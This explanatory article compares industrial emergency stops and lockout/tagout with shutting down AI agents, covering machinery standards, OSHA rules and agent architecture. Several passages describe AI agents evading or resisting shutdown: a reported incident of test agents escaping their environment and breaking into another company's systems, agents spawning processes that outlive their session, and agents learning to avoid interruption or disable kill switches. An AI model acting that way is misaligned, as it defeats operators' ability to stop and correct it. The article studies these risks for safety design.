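# Emergency stop and lockout/tagout practice as a model for shutting down AI systems

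## What an emergency stop and a lockout do, and what there is to stop in an AI system

An emergency stop is a function, familiar as a red button, that halts a machine through one human action to avert or reduce a hazard. Lockout/tagout is the practice of cutting a machine off from every source of energy and keeping it cut off while people work on it. In a lockout, the worker locks the isolating switch or valve in the safe position and keeps the key. In a tagout, the worker attaches a tag warning that nobody may operate the device, but the tag does not physically prevent anyone from doing so. An emergency stop is for a machine that is about to hurt someone, while lockout/tagout is for a machine that might start while someone is working on it.

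AI systems now carry out long tasks with access to real accounts and computers. Journalists, companies and legislators have borrowed the red emergency stop button as an image for halting these systems, but they have mostly left out the lockout.

### One jammed press

In *Safety-related Machine Controls for Maintenance Risk Reduction*, Etherton works through a typical jam. A 25-ton mechanical power press stamps parts in a die, and the operator triggers each stroke with a foot control. A part lands on a piece of scrap left in the die and sticks. To clear it, the operator has to remove the plastic barrier that normally keeps hands out. If the die closes at that moment, the operator loses a hand. The workers in the example are experienced and have a strong safety programme, but they use lockout only half the time. Etherton separately lists hurrying and easily bypassed protective measures as two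 other factors that make an injury more likely.

Etherton and McKenzie's *The Machine Operator's Jammed-Feedstock-Clearing Task* (2001) counted about 150 deaths a year in the United States between 1992 and 1998 among workers caught in machinery. At least a tenth of the case narratives mentioned a jam. *Safe interventions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says jams are dangerous partly because people plan the clearing of a blockage less carefully than scheduled maintenance.

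There are three ways to stop the press, and British law has a separate regulation for each. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safe use of work equipment* explains what each one is for.

The **normal stop** is the ordinary way to end production. It has to bring the equipment safely to a safe condition, which can mean letting the press finish its stroke or stopping several parts in sequence. It overrides the start control. Parts that endanger nobody, such as a guarded cooling fan, may keep running.

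The **emergency stop** is for the irregular event, say a hand moving towards the die as the stroke begins. It overrides the normal stop. The regulator tells employers not to use it for everyday stopping and not to treat it as a substitute for guards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which binds manufacturers, likewise makes the emergency stop a backup to other safeguards. It also requires the device to latch: the stop command holds until someone deliberately disengages the button, and disengaging it may only permit a restart, never cause one. (Machinery standards further sort stops into three categories, according to whether and when the power goes off.)

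**Isolation**, which is done before anyone reaches into the machine, means cutting off the energy supply and making sure that nobody can restore it by accident. For a small machine, unplugging it may be enough if the operator can see from every working position that the plug stays out. For the press, the worker opens the disconnect switch, puts a personal padlock on it, makes any remaining energy safe and checks that the machine is de-energized. Workplace rules require these steps in a fixed order.

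The American rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, lists unjamming among the servicing work it covers, and it applies even during production if a worker has to put any part of the body where the machine does its work. It exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, if other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a press that jams several times a shift might or might not qualify for this exemption, and the operator has a strong incentive to assume it does, because clearing the jam without a lockout is quicker.

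### Why the red button leaves the lock necessary

The Health and Safety Executive says that emergency stop controls are not suitable as a means of isolation. OSHA's definition of an energy isolating device also excludes them. Such a device must physically prevent the transmission or release of energy, and push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not qualify. An emergency stop button acts on the power through the control circuit, so the machine staying stopped depends on that circuit remaining in the state in which the button left it.

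Other people can undo an emergency stop. The Rubin Observatory's *Control Safety Systems* describes a technician working on a telescope mount with the emergency stop pressed. A colleague elsewhere can release the button and restart the mount without the technician's involvement. A padlock prevents this because the technician holds the only key.

Michigan State University's *Case 175* describes the death in Michigan of a 26-year-old operator who went into a pipe-drawing machine to pick up a grip that had fallen to the floor. The plant's procedure was to lock the main control switch and then press an emergency stop on the way in. A coworker who did not know the machine came over to help, apparently pressed "return" instead of the button that nudges the carriage along, and sent the carriage back at full speed. Nobody established whether the operator had pressed the emergency stop, so the case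 does not prove that a pressed button failed. But the state inspectors cited the firm for relying on an emergency stop to protect people inside the machine. The coworker could have undone even the "lock" on the control panel by turning the switch.

Etherton and McKenzie point out that "stop" has several meanings on a factory floor. For the operator, a machine has stopped when material no longer flows. For the control system, it has stopped when the logic devices are in a particular state. In terms of energy, it has stopped only once someone has locked out the sources and released any energy that remains. A press that has stopped only in the operator's sense, because material has jammed, may still be partway through its cycle and can move as soon as the material comes free.

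Stored energy can also move a machine after its motor stops. Many hydraulic machines keep fluid under pressure in accumulators, vessels that even out the load on the pump, and that pressure can still drive a ram. Leaking seals and worn valves can let the ram drift from where it stopped.

Etherton also describes a repairman who had already cleared a jam from a punch press and then took off a cover plate without de-energizing, locking or blocking the machine. The press cycled, and a fragment of the punch struck him in the chest and killed him. No one found out what had started the cycle. Perhaps the best argument for isolation is that a machine without energy cannot start, even from a cause nobody has identified, while a control can block only the causes its designer thought of.

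The emergency stop button is still necessary because isolation takes minutes, and a person whose sleeve is caught in the rollers has only seconds. Isolation can also create a hazard. The Health and Safety Executive warns that the power supply sometimes keeps equipment safe, and that halting a chemical process may make matters worse. The European Union lets certain circuits stay live to hold parts in place or to protect information. Engineers do not always keep the two functions in separate devices. For long conveyor lines, where the disconnect may be a long walk away, Etherton suggests highly reliable emergency stops that workers can lock. That is a sensible compromise, but such a stop would still fall outside OSHA's definition of an isolating device.

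### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, describes such systems as combinations of language models, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, sometimes with sensors and machinery attached. Because an agent has access to tools, it can delete a file, while a chatbot can only describe how to do so.

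Suppose a company sets an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one and to email each customer when the move is done. The lowest layer of this system is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. The file does nothing until a server loads and runs it. Each running copy is called an instance. An instance takes in text and can affect the world only through the text it puts out.

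The acting falls to the agent program, an ordinary piece of software that runs the model in a loop:

1. The program sends an instance the task, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The instance returns text. Some of it may be a request in an agreed format, for example to copy records 1 to 500.
3. The program reads the request, checks it against whatever limits its authors wrote in, and carries it out, using the company's password for the database.
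4. The program adds the result to the record and sends the whole thing back to an instance, which need not be the one that answered before.

The loop ends when the model's output contains no further request, or when the program reaches a limit on time, cost or steps. The model only emits requests, and the agent program carries them out. If the model outputs a request to delete the old database and the program does not execute it, the database is not deleted.

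This lets the operator intervene without relying on the model. Ending the agent program stops the loop but leaves much else in place.

| Part | What it is in the example | What remains after someone ends the agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A file on the developer's servers, or on anyone's computer if the developer released it openly | The file, unchanged |
| Servers running instances | Data-centre machines that usually serve many customers at once | The servers, still answering everyone else |
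| Agent program | The loop that carries out requests | Nothing running, until something starts it again |
| Credentials | Passwords for both databases and a key for the mail service | Valid access for any program that holds them |
| Tools | Database software, the mail service, a command line | The tools, along with any command already under way |
| Stored memory | Notes that the program saves and feeds back to the model later | The notes, from which a restarted agent can resume |
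| Scheduled jobs | A timer that launches the agent every night | The timer, which will launch it tonight |
| Messages already sent | Emails to customers and instructions to other programs | Whatever the recipients do with them |

The command line needs particular attention because a model can use it to have the agent program start another program, set a new timer or make a second copy of the loop. The new process then runs without the agent program. As a result, a list of parts that was complete when the company installed the agent may be out of date by the time someone wants to stop the agent.

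### From the "big red button" to the kill switch

The red button entered the AI debate through research on learning agents. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) came from work by Google DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Popular Science covered it in *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I*. The researchers proposed an "interruption policy", a signal that would "forcibly temporarily change the behaviour of the agent itself" rather than cut its power. Their worry, as Perez summarizes it, was that an agent that learns from experience might learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them.

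The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Interest in such requirements rose sharply after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, lawmakers in Washington and the governor of California were considering kill-switch proposals.

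Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that powerful AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run across many computers. OpenAI has an automated monitor that alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Blocking credentials is closer to a lockout than to an emergency stop, though the claim that the block holds against an agent trying to evade it comes from MuleSoft itself. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed putting the control in hardware, with chips that would not run without a valid licence.

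The Indian Express (2026) explicitly made the factory comparison and reported that most experts doubt it. They objected that the hardware is spread over many data centres, that power grids and financial systems are too interconnected for an abrupt shutdown of AI to be harmless, that hackers could seize the switch, and that groups of agents might work to disable it. Perez makes a different objection, that stopping is a practice rather than a device and needs rules about who may stop what and on what evidence. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "kill switch" but a weaker one of the industrial model, since much of the American lockout rule already covers who may apply a lock, what training they need, and who inspects the procedure each year.

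So the comparison deserves a test piece by piece. Some parts of the factory practice may carry over to AI systems roughly as they stand, some may need rebuilding from different materials, and some may have no counterpart at all. Four cases put the most strain on it:

- **Copies.** A press stands in one place, but a model can run as thousands of instances on many servers, and anyone who holds the weights can start another.
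- **Half-finished tasks.** An agent halted midway through the database move may leave customers in both databases, or in neither.
- **Dependent services.** Hospitals, banks or other software may rely on the halted system, so that the stop itself does harm.
- **Resistance.** A press cannot anticipate the button, whereas an agent may have reason to prevent a stop, to delay it or to prepare for it.

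## Machinery standards: three ways to stop and the rules for the emergency stop

A moving machine does not always stop quickly when its power is cut, and it can drop whatever it was holding. Designers therefore must decide how a machine should stop, and two international standards guide them. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2021), known as IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, covers only the emergency stop.

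### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the power at the actuators, the motors, cylinders and solenoids that make a machine move.

A category 0 stop removes that power at once and lets the machine stop through friction, gravity and any brake it has. It suits a slow conveyor that friction halts almost immediately. It also suits a mechanical press, in which a motor keeps a heavy flywheel turning and a clutch connects the flywheel to the ram. Switching off the motor would leave enough energy in the flywheel for another stroke. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition of ISO 13850, therefore also counts declutching the dangerous parts from their power source, with braking if necessary, as a category 0 stop.

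In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the machine's own power to slow it down, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. This suits centrifuges, large saw blades and robot arms, which would otherwise keep moving for a long time or stop in an awkward position.

A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterwards. It suits a machine that has to hold its position, such as a robot arm waiting with a part in its gripper, or a machine tool that pauses so the operator can measure the workpiece.

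ISO allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, but not category 2. After a category 2 stop, the motor still has power, and the machine stands still only because the control system holds it there. A faulty position sensor, a software error or a stray command could set it moving again. People press the emergency stop when something has gone wrong, before anyone knows whether the control system is at fault. Cutting the power prevents a control system fault from restarting the motor.

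A Category 1 stop relies on the control system for the short time that braking takes. Designers commonly guard against a control failure with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down.

### Why cutting the power can be the slower stop

If friction alone slows a carriage moving at 2 m/s along a horizontal axis, at a rate of 0.5 m/s², the carriage takes v/a = 4 seconds to stop and travels v²/2a = 4 metres. If the motor brakes it at 4 m/s², it takes 0.5 seconds and travels 0.5 metres. By the time the braked carriage stops, the coasting one has travelled 0.94 metres and is still moving at 1.75 m/s.

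| What happens when someone presses the button | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Power off at once, friction alone slows the carriage | 4 s | 4 m |
| Motor brakes, then power off | 0.5 s | 0.5 m |
| Power off at once, and a spring closes a brake of equal strength 0.1 s later | 0.59 s | 0.67 m |
| Motor fails to brake and keeps driving at 2 m/s until a timer cuts the power after 0.6 s | 4.6 s | 5.2 m |

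If the carriage has no brake, cutting the power stops it much more slowly than motor braking does. If it has a brake that closes by itself, cutting the power is almost as quick. When the motor fails to brake during a controlled stop, the carriage travels somewhat further than if the operator had cut the power. The designer has to weigh the large, dependable benefit of a faster stop against this rare failure.

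A controlled stop is sometimes used to halt a machine more gently than cutting the power would. *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), a guide from the trade magazine Control Design, gives the example of a high-friction machine carrying an unstable load that could fall over. A rigid, evenly filled stack of depth b and height h starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds g·b/h. For a stack 2 metres tall and 0.4 metres deep, the limit is about 2 m/s². If friction would halt the conveyor at 3 m/s², cutting the power tips the stack over. The stack stays upright if the conveyor instead slows at 1.5 m/s², which from a speed of 2 m/s takes 1.3 seconds and 1.3 metres.

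Raised loads need even more care. If only a motor holds a load one metre above the floor, cutting the power lets it fall, and it lands 0.45 seconds later at 4.4 m/s. With a spring-applied brake that takes a tenth of a second to grip, the load still drops about 5 centimetres, enough to crush a finger. In a category 1 stop, the motor can hold the load until the brake has closed, and then the power goes off.

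Power can fail before anyone presses a stop control. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), therefore requires that no moving part or piece held by the machine fall or fly out when the power supply fails or returns. It also requires that stopped parts not drift dangerously out of position. In practice, a lifting machine needs a brake or valve that holds the load without power.

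For similar reasons, an emergency stop rarely cuts all power. ISO notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running. A magnetic chuck is a table that holds a steel workpiece magnetically. If an electrically powered chuck lost its current under a spinning grinding wheel, the wheel could throw the workpiece across the room.

The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on the machine, and ISO leaves it to the designer's risk assessment. Control Design reports that most emergency stops are category 1 but gives no count.

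### The rules of ISO 13850

ISO's definition of the emergency stop covers hazards to people and damage to the machine or the work in progress. A single human action triggers the stop, such as pushing a mushroom-shaped button, pulling a rope beside a conveyor or, in some applications, pressing an uncovered foot pedal. The button is red, and any background behind it is yellow. A person caught in the machine may be able to make only one movement, so the machine must then stop without further human action.

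ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer has to consider those effects beforehand, for every moment of the machine's cycle, and choose the stop category, the deceleration and any shutdown sequence accordingly. This is probably the most demanding rule in the standard. It also makes the button usable by bystanders, because people hesitate when they have to wonder whether a stop will make matters worse.

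Some emergency stops don't meet this ideal. Perez describes a transit authority's escalators that came to a gentle halt within 60 inches in an ordinary stop, while an emergency stop took effect immediately and could injure riders. London's railway byelaws accordingly forbid passengers to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", on pain of a fine. Under such a rule, the person at the button must again weigh the effects of pressing it, which ISO wants to avoid.

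The stop must also be available at all times and take priority over all other functions in every operating mode. People often stand closest to the moving parts when a machine is in its setup or cleaning mode, so an emergency stop that worked only in production would be missing when they needed it most. The European Union applies the same principle to machines with several control panels. Using one panel may disable the others, but every stop button must keep working. ISO limits the stop's priority by requiring that it not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

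Without a latch to hold the stop command, an emergency stop button would halt the machine only while someone pressed it. The 2006 edition from ISO made mechanical latching compulsory and specified how the electrical contacts must open. The button's movement pulls them apart through rigid parts, without springs, so that even contacts that have stuck together separate. If the latch breaks, sending the stop command takes priority over holding it. European law also prohibits a button from latching in the pressed position without sending a stop command, so anyone who sees a pressed button can assume that the command was sent.

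Since resetting the button must not itself restart the machine, people must decide separately whether the danger is over and whether to resume work. The 2006 edition allowed a reset only at the place where someone had triggered the stop, and it required each pressed button to be reset. For rope-operated stops, the instructions had to require an inspection along the whole rope before the reset, to find out why somebody had pulled it. The person who pulled it may have seen something that isn't visible from the main panel. Even so, ISO states in a note that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, which isolation provides.

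Each emergency stop device has a span of control, the predetermined part of the machinery that it halts. By default this is the whole machine. The designer may choose a smaller span if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For example, if a robot loads trays onto a conveyor that runs through an oven, a button beside the robot should halt the robot and the loading end of the conveyor, but perhaps not the fan that draws fumes out of the oven. The designer has to consider how much of the machinery a person can see from the button, and which dangers that person could notice by sight, sound or smell.

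The spans of control of different emergency stops may overlap, but a person at the button must be able to tell what it stops. ISO prefers a pictogram or an obvious location to written instructions, because people are unlikely to read in an emergency. Someone who presses a button and reaches towards the wrong half of the line, believing it has stopped, is worse off than someone who had no button. Portable control units pose the same danger, because a disconnected unit still has a red button. The 2006 edition warned designers against any confusion between active and inactive buttons.

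The carriage example shows why the emergency stop may only back up guards and never replace them. If a person needs one second to notice the danger and reach the button, the carriage travels 2 metres before braking begins and 2.5 metres in all. Better brakes cannot shorten those first 2 metres, but a fence protects people without anyone having to notice the danger and react.

For the same reason, some machines need no emergency stop. ISO exempts hand-held machines and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, a stop can fail to help either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for.

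A backup that people rarely use can also fail unnoticed, so somebody has to test it. Mark Eitzman, a safety manager quoted in Control Design, points out that every test stresses the machine as a real emergency stop would. He advises balancing that wear against the risk and testing more often where an injury would be more severe or more likely.

### Automatic shutdown in process plants

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger. In a refinery or a chemical plant, a reaction can run out of control before anyone understands the readings, and simply switching the plant off may cause an explosion or toxic release. Perez calls the solution a sequenced shutdown, in which engineers design the order of steps in advance and build it into several layers of protection. Operators first respond to alarms. If that fails, an automatic system shuts the process down, with relief valves and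 physical containment as backup.

Another standard, IEC 61511, covers the automatic layer, a set of sensors, logic and valves that engineers call a safety instrumented system. Suppose a reactor mixes two liquids that give off heat as they react.

1. Sensors measure the temperature in the vessel.
2. The logic, a computer or a set of relays separate from the ordinary controls, compares the readings with a fixed threshold.
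3. When the temperature crosses the threshold, the logic closes the feed valve, so that no more material enters, and opens the cooling-water valve fully.
4. The stirrer keeps running, because the material already in the vessel goes on reacting and has to cool evenly.

In this plant's safe state, therefore, the feed has stopped but the cooling and stirring continue. Cutting all power would also stop the stirring, and perhaps the cooling, while the reaction kept producing heat.

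Engineers often design systems so that a loss of power or signal has the same effect as a crossed threshold. Compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, and an electric current keeps the air in. The logic shuts the valve by switching off the current, so a cut cable or a dead power supply shuts it too. If the valve needed current to close, a cut cable might go unnoticed until the reactor overheated. The cooling-water valve has its spring the other way round, so it opens when the current stops.

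This arrangement reveals hidden faults by causing a shutdown, but some of the shutdowns are unnecessary. Each unnecessary shutdown interrupts production, and restarting a plant has its own risks. Perez notes that the arrangement is dominant industry practice but that IEC 61511 does not require it. Designers often make the opposite choice for sprinkler-type fire systems, because a loose wire would otherwise flood the building.

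Sensors fail as well, and a common remedy is to install three and shut down when any two read too high. If each sensor has a probability p of 1 per cent of missing a real overheating, the probability that at least two of the three miss it is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10,000. A single sensor that wrongly reads too high also no longer stops the plant. The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, so the advantage disappears if the same technician has calibrated all three wrongly.

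Attackers can also target such a system. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the safety controllers and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A shutdown layer that runs on software needs protection from anyone who can change that software.

Fewer people have the authority to stop a process plant than to stop a machine on a factory floor. ISO calls for emergency stop devices within reach of anyone who might need them, whereas American federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of hazardous chemical processes to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at the Chevron refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rules differ because anyone can press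 an emergency stop button without having to think about its effects, but shutting down a plant by hand takes training.

### Current editions and the EU Machinery Regulation

The current edition of IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery*, is the sixth, published in 2016 and amended in 2021. IEC is preparing a seventh edition, and its committee draft moved to the next stage in February 2026. In June 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN, published the European version with its latest amendment, also titled *Safety of machinery*. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 remains in force, though ISO began a periodic review in October 2025.

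Standards of this kind give manufacturers detailed methods, while the law sets the goals. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. The European Union distinguishes three stops without using the category numbers:

- The normal stop has to end with the energy supply to the actuators switched off.
- The operational stop leaves the energy on where the work requires it, on condition that the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. This is close to category 2.
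- The emergency stop halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and where necessary triggers protective movements, such as reversing a pair of rollers.

Even in everyday work, then, leaving the power on is an exception that carries an extra duty. Where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. No control fault, power failure or lost network connection may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

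The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which in practice means machine learning. Their control systems may not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Manufacturers have to prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A safety function that relies on machine learning must pass a specific conformity assessment before the product goes on sale.

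EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational-safety body, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's text will determine how the AI Act's "stop button" clause is worded for machines.

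These provisions apply only to machinery, which the regulation defines as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. The stopping rules therefore cover a factory robot steered by an AI model but not an AI agent that moves customer records between databases, regardless of how much damage the agent could do.

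## Workplace rules: isolating energy and locking it out

Machinery standards rely on isolation to protect against unexpected start-up, and in the United States a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.147, specifies how employers must isolate a machine. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issued it as a final rule, *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). According to OSHA's account in the Federal Register (2019), the agency based its proposal mainly on Z244.1, a voluntary standard that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published in 1982.

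The regulation divides workers into two groups. Authorized employees apply the locks and do the servicing. Affected employees operate the machine or work near it, and they must be notified before the locks go on and after they come off.

### One lift, three kinds of energy

Take a lift that carries boxes up to a packing line. An electric motor raises the platform on a chain, a brake holds it at the top, and a compressed-air cylinder pushes the boxes off. The chain has worn out, and a mechanic has to work beneath the raised platform to replace it. OSHA requires six steps in a fixed order (the figures here are only illustrative):

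1. Preparation. Before anyone switches the lift off, the mechanic has to know the type and size of each energy and how to control it. At a pressure of 6 bar, a piston 100 millimetres across pushes with about 4,700 newtons, the weight of nearly half a tonne. A platform that falls 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 m/s. The electronic drive that feeds the motor holds about 680 volts inside.
2. Shutdown. The operator empties the platform, raises it to working height and stops the lift in the ordinary way. The shutdown has to be orderly, so that stopping the machine doesn't create a hazard of its own.
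3. Isolation. The mechanic opens the main disconnect switch, closes the valve on the air line and slides steel pins through the frame under the platform. Gravity has no switch, but a block counts as an isolating device.
4. Locks or tags. The mechanic puts a lock on the switch, the valve and the pins, each in its safe position.
5. Stored energy. The brake is still carrying the platform, so the mechanic eases it off until the weight rests on the pins, then opens a vent to let out the air trapped in the cylinder. Capacitors in the drive stay charged after the switch opens. If they discharge with a time constant of 60 seconds, the voltage takes 60 × ln(680/50), or about 157 seconds, to fall from 680 to 50 volts.
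6. Verification. Before touching the chain, the mechanic checks that the energy has really gone, with a voltmeter on the drive and the motor terminals, a look at the air gauge and the pins, and a press of the start button.

Pressing the start button is a weak test on its own, because an open guard door might keep the lift still even with the power on. Voltmeters can fail too, so electricians usually try the meter on a live circuit first. OSHA lets the employer choose the tests, but the employer's written procedure for the machine must specify them.

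One check may not be enough, because a leaking air valve can let pressure build up again behind the piston while the mechanic works. Where stored energy could return to a dangerous level, the mechanic has to keep checking until the work is done or the energy can no longer build up. Leaving the vent open would let the leaking air escape before pressure builds.

To return the lift to service, the mechanic first clears away the tools, checks that the lift is intact and makes sure that everyone is out of the way. The locks can then come off, and the operators must be told before anyone starts the lift. The mechanic also has to set the brake and take the slack out of the new chain before pulling the pins, or the platform will drop.

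Suppose the mechanic wants to run the lift briefly to check that the new chain sits properly. The regulation allows this, but the mechanic must first clear the tools and people and remove the locks. If more work is needed after the test, the mechanic must repeat the whole isolation sequence. This takes time, and it is one of the points where people are tempted to skip steps.

### Why a push button does not isolate anything

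OSHA's definition of an energy isolating device covers manually operated circuit breakers, disconnect switches, line valves and blocks, but not push buttons or other control-circuit devices.

The lift's disconnect switch separates the metal conductors that feed the motor, so current has no path. The stop button interrupts only a small signal, and a relay or a program must respond by stopping the drive. The full supply voltage remains at the drive's input. If the relay's contacts have welded together, or the program contains an error, the motor can start with the button still pressed in.

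OSHA wrote in the Federal Register that when it drafted the rule, it was concerned about broken components, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges, and improper use or maintenance. Any of these can make a control fail without anyone touching the button.

A disconnect switch can also fail, with one of its contacts staying closed after the handle moves to "off". But this is a simple fault in a known place, and a mechanic can find it with a voltmeter. A fault in a program may appear only under a particular combination of inputs, perhaps an hour after the mechanic has tested the start button.

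### Locks, tags and personal keys

If an isolating device can take a lock, the employer must lock it unless a tagging programme would protect workers equally well. To show that, the employer has to consider at least one further physical obstacle, such as removing a valve handle, blocking a switch or opening a second disconnect. On the lift, that could mean tagging the main switch and taking out the fuses. Since January 1990, isolating devices on machines that are newly installed or undergo major repair have had to accept a lock.

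The preference makes sense because a tag works only if people see, understand and obey it. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security. The cable tie that fastens a tag must withstand a pull of at least 50 pounds, but it only holds the tag in place and doesn't prevent anyone from moving the switch.

Locks and tags must identify the worker who applied them, and normally only that worker may remove them. Workers keep their own keys mostly because a supervisor at the switch may not be able to see whether a mechanic is still under the platform, while the mechanic always knows. A personal lock leaves the decision to restore power to the person who knows this and would be hurt by a mistake.

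On large jobs, it is impractical to put every worker's padlock on every isolating point. Eight people working on a machine with 12 points would need 96 locks. The usual remedy is a lockbox. A coordinator puts one lock on each point and places the 12 keys in a box, and each worker then fastens a personal padlock to the box, for a total of 20 locks. The box can't be opened until all eight workers have removed their padlocks, so any one of them can keep the machine off.

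For group work, OSHA requires protection equivalent to a personal lock. A named employee must be responsible for the group and able to find out which members are still exposed. According to the title of a letter in OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, authorized employees in a group must also have the opportunity to verify the isolation themselves, so a worker who arrives late does not have to rely on the coordinator's assurance.

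At a shift change, the danger is that equipment will be left unlocked after one crew removes its locks and before the next crew attaches its own. The employer needs a procedure for an orderly transfer. A simple one is for each incoming worker to attach a lock before the outgoing worker removes theirs.

Workers sometimes go home with the key while their lock is still on the lift. The employer may then have the lock removed, but only under a documented procedure for which it has trained its staff. It must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know the lock has been removed before they start work there again. These duties guard against someone restarting the lift while the worker is still inside it, and against the worker returning the next morning and reaching into it, believing that the lock is still on the switch.

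### The dispute over control-based methods

Modern machines have safety controls that hardly existed in 1989. A light curtain, for example, stops the machine when a hand breaks one of its beams. Other systems duplicate their relays and continuously check them for faults. Employers have long wanted to use these controls instead of locks for some servicing work.

OSHA agreed in one case, granting Nucor Steel Connecticut a permanent variance in 2016. The company had proposed a "trapped key" system for workers who had to grind the rolls of a rolling mill. A worker removed a key from the control panel, which kept the mill from restarting, and the group secured the key in a lockbox. OSHA judged the whole system rather than its parts. It concluded that the exposed workers kept personal control over the restart and could verify the shutdown by trying to start the machine, and that the company could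 tell who was exposed. It also concluded that internal failures such as welded contacts would not become critical without alerting the workers.

This case is a good example of how to test a substitute for a padlock, because OSHA asked whether the new system did what the lock had done. OSHA revoked the variance in 2023, but that is weak evidence against the technology, since a revocation can result from a change at the plant as easily as from a safety problem.

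Because of the Nucor case, OSHA thought it might have grounds to amend the rule, and in May 2019 it asked the public for information. OSHA thought control-based methods mostly suited tasks such as machine setup, which are too substantial for the minor-servicing exemption but do not require workers to take much of the machine apart or enter places that are hard to escape from quickly. It asked whether a component could break while the system still signalled that conditions were safe, and how robot operators protect their software from malware and tampering.

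OSHA still enforces its 1989 regulation, but the voluntary standard on which it based the rule, ANSI Z244.1, has since moved away from it. ANSI reaffirmed the 1982 text without changes in 1988 and 1992. The 2016 edition kept lockout as the primary approach but allowed "alternative methods" if an employer first assessed the risks and showed that the method would protect people effectively. The American Society of Safety Professionals, which publishes the standard with ANSI, announced the current edition in December 2024 and describes it as voluntary (ASSP, 2024). According to Fortress Safety, which sells machine-safety equipment, this edition puts alternative methods on the same level as lockout, gives guidance on when lockout is still required and adds material on cybersecurity.

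The best argument for changing the rule is that slow mechanical procedures encourage workers to take shortcuts during quick tasks such as clearing a jam. 3E's *LOTO 4.0*, a trade-press account of the dispute, reports that the lawyer Melissa Peters made this argument in testimony to Congress, where she called the rule "frozen in 1989 technology".

Which method protects workers better can depend more on how often they use it than on how rarely it fails. Suppose a lock protects the worker in 9,999 of 10,000 jobs where someone applies it, but workers apply it only half the time, as in Etherton's example of the jammed press. Suppose a control-based method protects the worker in 999 of 1,000 jobs where someone uses it, and workers use it 95 per cent of the time. The lock then leaves workers unprotected in about 50 per cent of jobs and the control-based method in about 5 per cent, although the lock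 is ten times less likely to fail when used. If workers applied the lock 99 per cent of the time, it would leave them unprotected in only about 1 per cent of jobs and would be the better choice. The better method will therefore differ from plant to plant, depending on how often workers use each one.

Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional who also thinks the rule needs updating, told 3E about a case in which a contractor and a host company misunderstood each other about a computer-based lockout. Unlike a padlock on a disconnect switch, the lockout depended on a computer system. When a crew powered that system down, equipment that workers believed they had isolated came back on while an electrician was working on it, nearly killing him.

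The word "unexpected" is also legally disputed, since the regulation covers only unexpected energization or start-up and the release of stored energy. In 1996, in a case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that an employer need not lock out a machine if it can show that its automated systems rule out an unexpected start. OSHA proposed a change in 2016 that would have made this harder to show, but the word is still in the regulation. *OSHA Proposes a Material Change to its LOTO Standard* (2016), an industry-side commentary in the National Law Review, criticized the proposal.

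The update has been delayed repeatedly. OSHA's *Spring 2021 Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2021) listed it at the proposed-rule stage. O'Connor (2022), in *Lockout/Tagout Standard Update*, reported a target of September 2022. By June 2023 the government had moved it to "long-term" actions with a target of August 2024, according to Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023).

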